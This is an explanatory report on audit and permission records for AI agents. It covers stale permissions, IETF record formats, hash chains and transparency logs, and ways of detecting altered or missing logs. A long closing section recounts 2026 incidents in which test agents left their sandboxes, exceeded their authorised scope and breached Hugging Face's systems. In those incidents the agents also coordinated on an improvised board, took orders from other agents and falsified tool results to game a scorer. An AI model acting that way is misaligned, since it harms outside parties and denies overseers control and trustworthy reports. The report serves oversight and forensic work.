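1. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may edit. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie, which contains a timestamp in encoded form.
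2. The document service stores the zookie with the new version of the text.
3. When Bob asks to read the document, the service sends the stored zookie with its question.
4. Zanzibar answers from permission data at least as recent as the zookie's timestamp. That data includes Bob's removal, so he gets no access.

The method depends on reliable timestamps across data centres, which Zanzibar gets by storing its data in Spanner. Alice's change took effect before Charlie's check began, so it has the earlier timestamp.

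A zookie only limits how old the permission data may be. Suppose Charlie last edited the document on Monday, Alice removes Bob's access on Wednesday at 10:00:00, and Bob opens the document two seconds later. Zanzibar may use permission data that is a few seconds old and let him in. Its rules allow this because the text hasn't changed since Monday. An auditor who finds Monday's zookie in the record can't tell whether the data used for the check included Wednesday's change. The record should also contain the time of the permission data that Zanzibar used.

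Given that time, Zanzibar could in principle repeat the check, because it keeps old versions of its permission statements and can evaluate them as of an earlier moment. It deletes old versions after a set period, but it also offers a feed of all changes in order, which an operator could store and replay years later.

### Stale permissions

The enforcement point may act on permissions that have already changed. This happens in three common ways.

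A permission or a request may change after a program checks it but before the action takes place. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Suppose a payment program checks the agent's permission at 17:55 and queues a refund, and the bank processes the queue at 02:00. If a supervisor withdraws the permission at 18:30, the bank still pays the refund. Someone could also edit the queued amount from €24 to €240 after the check. The best remedy is to check again immediately before the payment. Where that isn't possible, the record must include the time of the check, the time of the payment and a hash of exactly what the program checked.

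Cached policies cause a shorter delay. By default, each copy of OPA checks for a new bundle every one to two minutes, and it keeps using the old one if it can't reach the server. For a minute or two after a change, one copy may allow a refund that another denies. The revision in the decision log shows which policy applied, and the company should also record when each copy loaded each revision.

A token can remain valid after the permission behind it is withdrawn. The refund agent's token was valid from 10:15 to 10:20. Suppose a supervisor withdrew the agent's permission at 10:16:00 and the agent paid another refund at 10:18:30. If the payment system checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it will accept the request. The granted permission ended at 10:16, but the effective permission lasted until 10:20. Unless the agent had received notice of the withdrawal, the fault is in how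 the company withdraws permissions, because the system still allowed the refund. An auditor who compares the refund only with the grant will instead report that the agent acted without permission.

The payment system can close this gap by checking every token with the login server, but this adds a request each time and makes the payment system dependent on that server. A company may reasonably accept a four-minute delay for small refunds but not for large ones. Either way, the record should show whether the payment system made this check.

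The permission part of the refund's record could then look like this (the field names are invented).

```json
"permission": {
  "exercised": "refunds:create",
  "authority_of": "example-shop",
  "limit_eur": 500,
  "decision": "allow",
  "decision_id": "4ca636c1-55e4-417a-b1d8-4aceb67960d1",
  "decided_by": "opa-eu-3",
  "decided_at": "2026-03-04T10:15:06.900Z",
  "policy_revision": "57",
  "group_data_as_of": "2026-03-04T10:14:30Z",
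  "token_status_checked": false,
  "snapshot_hash": "sha256:9f2c…",
  "mandate": "message/s-5520/3"
}
```

A refusal needs the same fields, plus the rule that led to it.

### Authorization Transition Records in the IETF draft

Kühlewind, of the telecoms company Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, have proposed a common format for such records. Their draft has four types of record, which share an identifier so that an auditor can connect them.

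| Record type | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Interaction Record | Prompts, responses, instructions, approvals and refusals |
| Action Record | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect |
| Delegation Record | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits |
| Authorization Transition Record | A change in permissions, such as a grant, an approval, a narrowing, a withdrawal or an expiry |

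The last type makes replay possible. Each record contains the previous state, the new state, what triggered the change and who was responsible for it. In the draft, authorisation can change during a task, because an agent may ask for an extra approval or start a sub-agent with fewer permissions. Suppose the log for one of the refund agent's runs contains these transitions.

| Time | Trigger | Previous limit | New limit |
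|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Initial grant | None | €200 |
| 10:05 | Supervisor's approval | €200 | €500 |
| 10:30 | Expiry of the approval | €500 | €200 |
| 11:00 | Withdrawal | €200 | None |

The auditor finds the limit at 10:15:07 by reading the new state in the last transition before that time. The limit was €500, so the €240 refund was within it.

The previous states help the auditor detect missing records. If the 10:05 record were missing, she would see that the limit was €200 after the first transition but €500 before the next one, so she would know to look for another record. But if both the 10:05 and 10:30 records were missing, the remaining ones would be consistent and the refund would look like a breach. Sequence numbers would expose that gap. An expiry is especially easy to miss because nobody does anything at that moment, so the software has to record it automatically or the auditor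 has to work it out from the original grant.

The draft's sample transition names the user who approved the permission change, but it has no field for which of the two agents in the sample run the change applied to. The samples also don't form a single consistent history. An agent with write access creates a calendar entry at 10:00, but the transition at 10:02 shows a change from read-only access to read and write access. The transition might concern the sub-agent, or the samples might be unrelated. Kühlewind and Birkholz call the field names placeholders and the samples only illustrations, but a final format would have to identify the holder of the permissions.

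Replay within one run also misses changes made outside it. If an administrator lowers the limit for all agents at 10:10, that change doesn't belong to any particular run, so its record may not carry the run's identifier. The company would have to record a transition in every affected run, or the auditor would have to combine the run's records with the general change log.

The format depends on services taking part. In a reply to the proposal, Sweeney (2026), an engineer building a product for passing credentials to agents, wrote that many shopping sites recognise a user only by a session cookie, a value that the browser sends after login. He asked for a form of evidence that works without OAuth, and for guidance on chains in which one step uses a cookie or a fixed key. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened. Their design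 also calls for a recorder that is independent of the agent.

The proposal has no official standing. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May 2026 for a meeting to form a working group, which would have written standards for the records and for passing their identifiers between systems. One reason she gave was that existing logs and authorisation systems together don't show how permissions changed during execution. The request's history shows that the IETF declined it on 6 July without giving a reason. She and Birkholz published version 01 of the draft as individuals on 7 September, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless they renew it. The first IETF meeting after that version is in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026.

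## Who writes the record, and whether it can be trusted

The permission fields in the refund's record are useful only if the auditor can trust the recorder, the component that wrote them. She has to check three separate properties.

- A record is true if the event happened as the record states.
- A record is unaltered if nobody has changed it since the recorder wrote it. Security engineers call this integrity.
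- A log is complete if no record is missing.

Suppose the agent pays a refund of €240. If its software records €24, the record is false from the start. If the software records €240 and an administrator changes the figure to €24 in April, the record is false from then on. If the software writes nothing, the log is incomplete.

A signature or hash can reveal only that a record was altered. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A false record of €24 passes the check if the software itself signed the wrong figure, and an event that was never recorded has no signature to check.

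*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a coding agent called aider. An agent's harness is the software that runs the model and calls tools for it, and it usually also writes the log. The researchers had aider's harness protect its log with hashes, then made it leave out a model reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in 14 others. The hashes verified in all 28 runs.

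Reading a log carefully doesn't help much in detecting whether someone has altered it. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and human readers whether anyone had altered them. The AI model best at telling the altered records from the originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The researchers had refined the changes until they were hard to spot, so cruder falsifications would probably be easier to detect. An auditor needs a second record to compare with the first to find careful falsifications.

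### Four places to record

A recorder can be in one of four places, and each gives it a direct view of different parts of the envelope.

| Place | What the recorder can observe directly | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent, where the model writes its own account | The action the model proposes and the reason it states | Times, the exact calls sent, and their results |
| In the harness | The prompt, the model's replies, the calls sent, the answers received, and any sub-agents started | Whether an action took effect, and which permissions other systems applied |
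| At the enforcement point | The request, the credentials presented, the rule applied, the decision and its time | Why the agent made the request, which earlier agents were involved, and what happened afterwards |
| At the service that carries out the action | The amount, recipient, time and outcome, and the account used | Whether a person or an agent acted, for whom, and why |

No single recorder can supply every value in the envelope firsthand. For the refund, the best source is the payment system for the amount and the harness for the cause. The envelope should therefore identify its recorder and mark the values that the recorder copied from elsewhere.

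For most agents, the only record is the one the harness keeps. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. These results came from running a language model on the source code, and a model from another company gave the same result for 15 of the 16 frameworks.

A common alternative is for a gateway between the agent and its tools to write the record. The gateway in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) directly captures the target system, the operation and the outcome. It then attaches identifiers for the actor and the chain of delegation, which it has to create or validate. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the enforcement point also receives information about whether an instruction came from the principal or from text the agent retrieved. The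 gateway can't determine this from the request alone, so if the harness reported it incorrectly, the gateway's record would contain the same error. The gateway records every decision, including refusals and requests it sends to a person for review.

A gateway can observe all of an agent's tool calls only if the agent has no other route to its tools. *Mandato* (2026) describes a gateway that meets this condition because the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway. An agent might still edit a file on its own machine without using any of those servers. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a component that signs or refuses each request an agent makes with credentials, and records the request as it does so. It can't observe file edits, so it accepts reports of them from the harness and labels those reports "runtime-reported".

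A recorder in the right place can still record too little. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but not the query or the data returned. An auditor can tell from this log that the call happened but can't reconstruct it.

In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) uses one central program to both make decisions and record them. Agents may only propose changes. The program checks each proposal against fixed rules, makes the change if the rules allow it, and writes exactly one log entry per decision. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each amount is within the budget, but together they exceed it, so the program refuses the second proposal and records which rule it would have broken. Sterling proves that every decision enters the log,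 but leaves it to other software to record outside information accurately, so the log could show a correct decision based on a wrong figure.

### The interceptors of Vispute and Kadam

Vispute and Kadam let the agent write its own account and check it against three other recorders, which they call interceptors.

1. A wrapper around each tool server logs every request and response.
2. A hook in the command shell logs every command, with its arguments and time, before it runs.
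3. A background program logs every file that anyone creates, changes or deletes in the agent's working directories.

The agent can read these logs but cannot change them. After the run, a program called the reconciler compares them with the agent's account. It looks for hidden actions, which are intercepted calls missing from the account, and fabricated actions, which are calls in the account that are missing from the logs. It also compares each tool's name and inputs.

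Comparing the inputs catches the agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its call named Ashburn. The other checks could have missed this error because the agent did make a search. Published evidence of agents misreporting their actions or altering records is mainly individual cases like this one, which don't show how often agents do this.

The reconciler gives each run a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The score has five parts: the share of tool-server calls covered, the share of shell commands covered, the rate of matching tool names, the rate of fabricated calls and the rate of hidden calls. Vispute and Kadam give no formula for combining them, and none of the five specifically measures file changes. A run can also score high despite a serious problem. If the score were the share of calls that match, a run with 199 correctly reported searches and one hidden payment would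 score 0.995. An auditor should therefore look at the individual mismatches.

Vispute and Kadam have published no fidelity scores. They plan to report the average score and the types of mismatch over many runs, and to test whether longer investigations score worse. Even a perfect score would not show whether the agent's stated reasons are true, because the interceptors capture only what the agent did.

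### The case for an independent recorder

The company that runs the agent would normally also control the interceptors, so its customers and partners may not trust the interceptors. According to Surapani and colleagues, a NIST centre has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems. Kühlewind and Birkholz go further in their IETF draft, calling for a recorder that is separate from the user, the agent and the tools, and that signs records with its own key. They argue that an agent's own records may be useful, but can't serve as proof for a third party if the agent's operator later denies them.

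In their design, the user's software, the agent and the service also each record their own part. The service records the request it received, not the agent's report of it. This would help a user who asked for a cheap flight and got an expensive ticket. If his agent's record shows a request for the cheapest fare but the booking agency's record shows a request for business class, the auditor knows to investigate that request.

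The draft adds two optional safeguards. Attestation is evidence of what software was running, and how it was configured, when it produced a record. A transparency log is a separate register that makes it hard to deny later that a record existed. Running the recorder on the same machine as the agent is simpler, but Kühlewind and Birkholz want a company that does this to register the records in such a log.

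If a service refuses to record what happened, the auditor has no service record to compare with the agent's record. The operators of the agent, the recorder and the service can also collude to produce false records that agree with one another.

### A hash chain of three records

A hash chain protects the order of records as well as their content. The program computes each record's hash, or link, from the record and the previous link. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this toy example multiplies the previous link by 7, adds 13 times the amount, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 100.

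| Record | Amount | Calculation | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €240 | 7 × 100 + 13 × 240 = 3,820 | 820 |
| 2 | €450 | 7 × 820 + 13 × 450 = 11,590 | 590 |
| 3 | €80 | 7 × 590 + 13 × 80 = 5,170 | 170 |

If someone changes the second amount to €45, the auditor recalculates the second link as 7 × 820 + 13 × 45 = 6,325, whose last three digits are 325 instead of the recorded 590. If the editor also replaces 590 with 325, the third link comes out as 315 instead of 170. To hide the edit, the editor has to replace every later link too.

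The toy method is easy to defeat because an amount of €1,450 also gives 590. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind. A real chain also covers the whole record, so both sides must write its fields in the same order and format to get the same hash. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026), an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, specifies such a format. It also derives the starting value from the session's identifier, so that nobody can pass off the start of one session's chain as another's.

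### Why the operator must not hold the only copy

If the operator holds the only copy of the three records, he can change €450 to €45 and replace the last two links with 325 and 315. The new chain passes every check. An auditor can detect the change only if somebody outside the operator's control kept the old final link, 170.

The operator could also delete the third record, because the first two would still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens AI agents' genetic designs for biosecurity risks. The paper acknowledges both weaknesses in the system's log, and its remedy is for a second party to keep the final hash and the number of records.

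Computing the links with a secret key stops intruders who don't have the key from recomputing the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested five kinds of tampering on such a chain, 100 times each, and the check caught every attempt. However, the simulated attacker did not know the key, and an operator who does can still recompute the chain.

*Agent Authenticator* deals with this by sending the latest link in the chain to each service along with the agent's request. Each service then holds evidence of the chain at that moment, and the operator would have to get all of them to discard it.

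Transparency logs provide a shared place for such evidence. They usually use a Merkle tree. To build one, a program hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, is left. Changing any record changes the root. To prove that a record is one of eight, the operator supplies three other hashes: those of the neighbouring record, the neighbouring pair and the other half of the tree. For a million records, 20 hashes are enough.

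A company submits a signed record to the log, or only the record's hash if the content is confidential. The log adds the submission to the tree and returns a receipt, a signed statement that the tree contains it. Nobody can then plausibly deny that the record existed with that content when the company registered it. The log's operator could still show different trees to different people, so auditors need to compare the roots they receive. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend using several logs if one of them might be compromised. A receipt doesn't show that the record is true, because the log accepts whatever the company submits.

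A trusted timestamp is simpler. The company sends a hash of the record to a timestamp authority, which adds the time from its own clock and signs both. This proves that the record existed by that time. An employee who writes an approval in October and dates it March can get only an October timestamp. But an employee who prepared both an approval and a refusal in March, and had both timestamped, could later show whichever suited him. A transparency log would expose this if its entries included record numbers, because it would contain two versions of the same record.

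### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain with Merkle trees and a blockchain, a public ledger kept jointly by many computers so that no single party can easily change old entries. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and stores eight kinds of information:

- the action that the model proposed
- the policy check and its result
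- any human approval
- what actually ran
- its effects
- the sources and environment the agent used
- the versions of the code
- who delegated the task.

The records exclude the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between providers and raises privacy problems. The recorder links the events in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them, and combines each root with the previous one. Only the combined root goes on the blockchain. The operator keeps the contents, encrypted with a separate key for each event, so it can disclose three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

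Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four attacks at ten positions each in a log of 10,000 simulated events. The table shows how many they detected as they added each layer of protection.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Change the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
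| Show two parties different histories | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event, which has no later link to reveal the change. These percentages apply to an attacker who leaves the other links unchanged. An attacker who recomputed them, as in the toy example, could edit or delete any event without the plain chain detecting it.

The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. These figures are totals according to the paper's table, though its abstract describes them as added overhead. A plain log took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder signs a blockchain transaction after every hundredth event. This overhead is negligible compared with a typical tool call.

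At the fees the paper assumes, publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain, or about $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of events are unpublished at any time, and an intruder who takes over the machine can still rewrite them. Smaller batches shorten this period but cost more.

The recorder also made searches more precise. A text search of the plain log for a particular policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the recorder's separate fields returned only the correct one. The improvement came from storing the data in separate fields, so a company could get it without a blockchain.

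Most of the events were simulated, but the researchers replayed 38 events from five real coding tasks to measure the delay. They did not test the blockchain against a transparency log or timestamp authority. By their analysis, a company that only wants to audit itself can use a hash chain on storage that prevents overwriting, and two companies that already agree on an auditor may do better with a transparency log or timestamp authority. The blockchain is worth using mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone neutral.

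Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not aim for completeness. If an action bypasses the recorder, there is no event for the chain to protect.

### How to find missing records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that an auditor can't confirm that an agent always followed a policy by checking only the operator's own log. Any log that passes the check could come from an agent that did only what the log records, or from one that also did something forbidden that its operator left out. The log would be identical in both cases, including its signatures and hashes, so the check would give the same answer. If it confirmed that the agent always followed the policy, it would be wrong in the second case.

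Records can go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which 9.66% of records disappeared without an error message when two programs wrote to the same log at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Dai and colleagues found another cause in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. Its harness rejects any reply with more than one tool call and asks the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records that looked complete were missing calls for this or a similar reason.

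Gaps in sequence numbers reveal only records that disappeared after the recorder numbered them. SWE-agent's refused replies would leave no gap, because the harness never created records for them.

Heartbeats, short messages sent at regular intervals, show when the recorder stopped. *Agent Authenticator* signs its heartbeats, so an administrator who switches it off leaves a gap that they can't fill later. A heartbeat shows that the recorder was running, but not whether the agent acted by a route it doesn't record. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends also recording at the start which recorder is in use and the system's state, then regularly comparing the records with the system.

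The best way to check an agent's records is to compare them with another party's, in both directions. In a case that Zhao and colleagues constructed, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the mail gateway lists four. An email that appears only at the gateway suggests a missing record, and one that appears only in the agent's log suggests an invented one. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, but the log may also have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor leaves the question open until another record shows which software sent the email.

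Dai and colleagues tested this kind of matching on coding agents. They kept a second log outside the harness. One part recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, and another recorded every process started and every file changed. They fixed the comparison rules before running the agents 84 times. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. An earlier test had found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, until the researchers added exceptions to the rules. The later test is better evidence because they could not adjust the rules to fit its records.

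They also tried a deception that was harder to detect, in which the software changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the harness's log. The record of model traffic therefore contained the same false result. The process record showed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, because it included the failure code from the test program itself. A second log needs to cover what the agent's software did as well as what the model read and wrote.

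An operator who controls the second log can falsify it too. Dai and colleagues checked theirs against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched exactly. For a refund, the bank can provide a similar check. If the shop runs both the agent and the payment system, the auditor should compare both systems' records with the bank's statement, and each payment should carry an identifier that appears in all three.

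## What the records showed in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Both companies had extensive records, and outside investigators read many of OpenAI's. The incident is therefore a good test of which envelope fields matter in practice.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. Each should have worked alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates.

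| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network |
| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage that the agents caused |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises a further alert |
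| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised on one of OpenAI's servers. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

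### How two companies found that they had the same incident

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It could tell that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the attack when it disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

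OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July by matching their records. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. While investigating, it had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

A trace identifier in the agents' requests would probably not have brought the companies together sooner, because the agents sent many requests through other organisations' computers and nothing required those computers to pass an identifier on.

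### Rebuilding the times

METR's investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. A transcript records one agent's run, including its reasoning and tool calls. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but individual actions had no timestamps, and many agents ran for several days.

The times did exist somewhere, because OpenAI retrieved exact ones for 20 actions when the investigators asked. But it said it couldn't do this for all the transcripts with the time and computing power available. Recorded times are of little use to an auditor who can't practically match them to events.

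The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the steps in between by spacing them evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:20 at step 240, this method would place step 210 at 14:05. But if step 205 was a command that ran for 15 minutes, step 210 actually happened at about 14:16.

To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. However, known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where times are easy to estimate.

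The timestamps were accurate enough for the main events. METR dates the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials to around 09:40 on 10 July and the first commands that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers to around 16:00 on 11 July. OpenAI's table gives 09:41 and 16:07. The two sources are not fully independent, since METR relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details. The order of smaller events is less certain. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool results earlier than the agent that first showed the others how to do it, but METR notes that its timestamps might be wrong.

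### Telling 1,200 agents apart

Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for the server that held the message board, so the credential couldn't identify an individual agent. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. But the board that the agents set up two days later didn't check identity either, so an agent could post under any name.

This confused the agents themselves. On 13 July one of them posted under another's name by mistake and set off an unwanted reaction. Some agents then began to sign their messages. By the end of the day, 19 had published keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first published the key under that name, but not which agent that was.

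METR's investigators identified the writers another way, by searching the transcripts for the action that posted each message. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the writer and the exact action for 93, only the likely writer for six, and neither for one.

The search worked so well only because the final set of transcripts was nearly complete. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, missed most of the relevant activity. Of about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, OpenAI could trace only a quarter to writers in that set.

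The totals also depend on how the investigators counted. They got the figure of 1,200 largely by searching the transcripts for the board's address, and the figure of 700 by having a language model read the transcripts and judge which agents had taken part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

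### What led to the attack

The messages and transcripts together show much of the chain of causes. On 9 July an agent asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The next day another agent found some and posted them. It was probably acting on an assignment from a third agent, but METR infers this from a remark in the agent's reasoning about whom it had to report to. A causation identifier would have recorded which message prompted the search.

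The agents' aims are harder to establish, and the accounts differ. Fortune (2026) describes the agents as looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. It quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also writes that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

METR's investigators had the agents' written reasoning, which suggests a different main aim. They used a language model to label the motives of 100 agents from the hour in which the largest number joined the attack. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, the program that marked the test, and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. Either aim could lead an agent to open the same files, so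 Hugging Face would have had trouble distinguishing the two using only its own logs.

The reasoning also revealed a mistake that no link between events would have shown. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and had worked out the answers by another route. They concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject such answers, so they tried to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

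These labels may be unreliable. The investigators had no time to examine them in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that assigned them, had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The agents' reasoning may also have left out some of their real motives.

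At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The cause is still unknown, though METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs. A record of each stop and its cause would have shown why they stopped.

### Permission and mandate

The agents exceeded their instructions, which allowed them to attack only a specified target through a specified flaw. Many acknowledged this limit in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," and another decided not to take part in the attack.

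The agents built their first message board in May with credentials that OpenAI had given them, without needing to exploit any flaw. Technically they had permission, although nobody had intended that use. At Hugging Face, they used real users' credentials that someone had exposed on the internet. A record that the system accepted a valid credential would be accurate there, but it would not show whether the credential's owner had agreed.

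Agents also treated one another's messages as authorisation. One acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature, then reported acting "per SIGNED" authorisation. Even a genuine signature would have proved only that another agent had approved the action, and that agent had no authority to give. A mandate field pointing to the source message would have shown whether each instruction came from OpenAI or from another agent.

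### Falsified and missing records

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents falsified the result of a tool call. In one case, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents aimed to deceive the scorer, and METR found little sign that they aimed to deceive people. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful falsification would be harder to find.

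OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two statements may concern different runs or logs. Either way, an auditor would have to find out which copy of the record a tool's result came from before relying on it.

Other parts of the record were lost because the agents' environments sometimes reset to an earlier state, which deleted the latest part of the transcript. METR estimates that this removed the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after they found the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from such a gap. The agent that sent them later found messages under its own name that it had no record of sending. The messages survived because the board was stored separately from the transcripts.

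By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system the board ran on, and OpenAI didn't copy the board's contents until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed anything important, but can't exclude it. An older board disappeared from the running system on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server to repair the damage. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage, but METR's investigators saw no board messages from the ten days before the replacement.

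The records of the Hugging Face incident therefore support these verdicts.

| Question | Verdict | Whose records | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When? | Answered for the main events, partly answered for single actions | Both companies' | A time on each action in the transcripts |
| Because of what? | Partly answered | OpenAI's transcripts and the agents' message board | Links from actions to the messages behind them, and the reason why runs stopped |
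| By whom? | Answered for the company, and for nearly all sampled messages | Both companies' for the company, OpenAI's for the agents | A verified identity for each agent |
| With what permission? | Mandate answered, permissions partly answered | OpenAI's instructions and transcripts, and its account of the credentials | The permissions in force at each action |

### Warnings that OpenAI had on record

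Better event envelopes would have made the investigation faster and more certain, but they might not have prevented the attack. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Around 26 May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. After the alert of 27 June, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. After the alert of 5 July, responders found that someone had taken over the server with administrator rights. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know at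 that point that the message board existed.

The June responders knew the most important facts: which evaluation was responsible and roughly what the agents were doing. That knowledge did not reach the people who decided in July whether to resume, and missing metadata doesn't explain why. A link from the July incident's file to the June one might have helped, but only if someone had followed it.

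OpenAI also had records that nobody was reading at the time. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and about leaving the sandbox, but OpenAI had mainly monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company was assessing its own system and already knew what to look for, but the estimate does suggest that the transcripts contained the relevant information early enough to act on.

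### Three delays in the Medicare case

The delay was much longer in an incident involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal was accessed on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Such a period can contain three delays, and each has a different remedy.

- Delay in recording is the time from the event until its record enters the store. A company shortens it by repairing the software that collects records.
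- Delay in noticing is the time from then until someone recognises what the record means. Better monitoring shortens it.
- Delay in reporting is the time from then until the affected party hears of it. This depends on who may decide to send the notice, and how quickly.

If the record entered the store on the day of the access, noticing the access took 44 to 74 days, depending on which day in August it was noticed, and reporting it took another 10 to 40. If the record arrived late, part of the 44 to 74 days was a delay in recording. An ingestion time would show whether the record was late. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI recognised its agents' part nine days after the first compromise and told Hugging Face the same day.

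An event record can't include the time when someone later discovers the event, so the company should record the discovery and the notification as separate events, each with a time, an actor and a link to the original event. Otherwise an auditor has to accept "August" without evidence, even though the company's responsibility for the delay depends on the exact day.

The three dates give the timing of the Medicare incident, at least to the day, but they don't show what led to the access, which agent or other program was responsible, or what permission it had.

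### What old transcripts made possible

On 30 July, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disclosed incidents in its own evaluations that dated back to April. If the transcripts had been kept for only 60 days, even those from the last day of April would have been gone by the end of June, before the Hugging Face incident gave anyone a reason to look. The disclosure shows only roughly when the incidents happened. To establish cause, actor and permission, an auditor would need the transcripts and a record of each evaluation's instructions and network access.

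Stored transcripts also let investigators ask questions nobody had thought of at the time. METR's first search for deception missed the falsified tool results, but a later search of the transcripts found them. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of training and evaluation runs. It found that during one of the main model's training runs, agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to use, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

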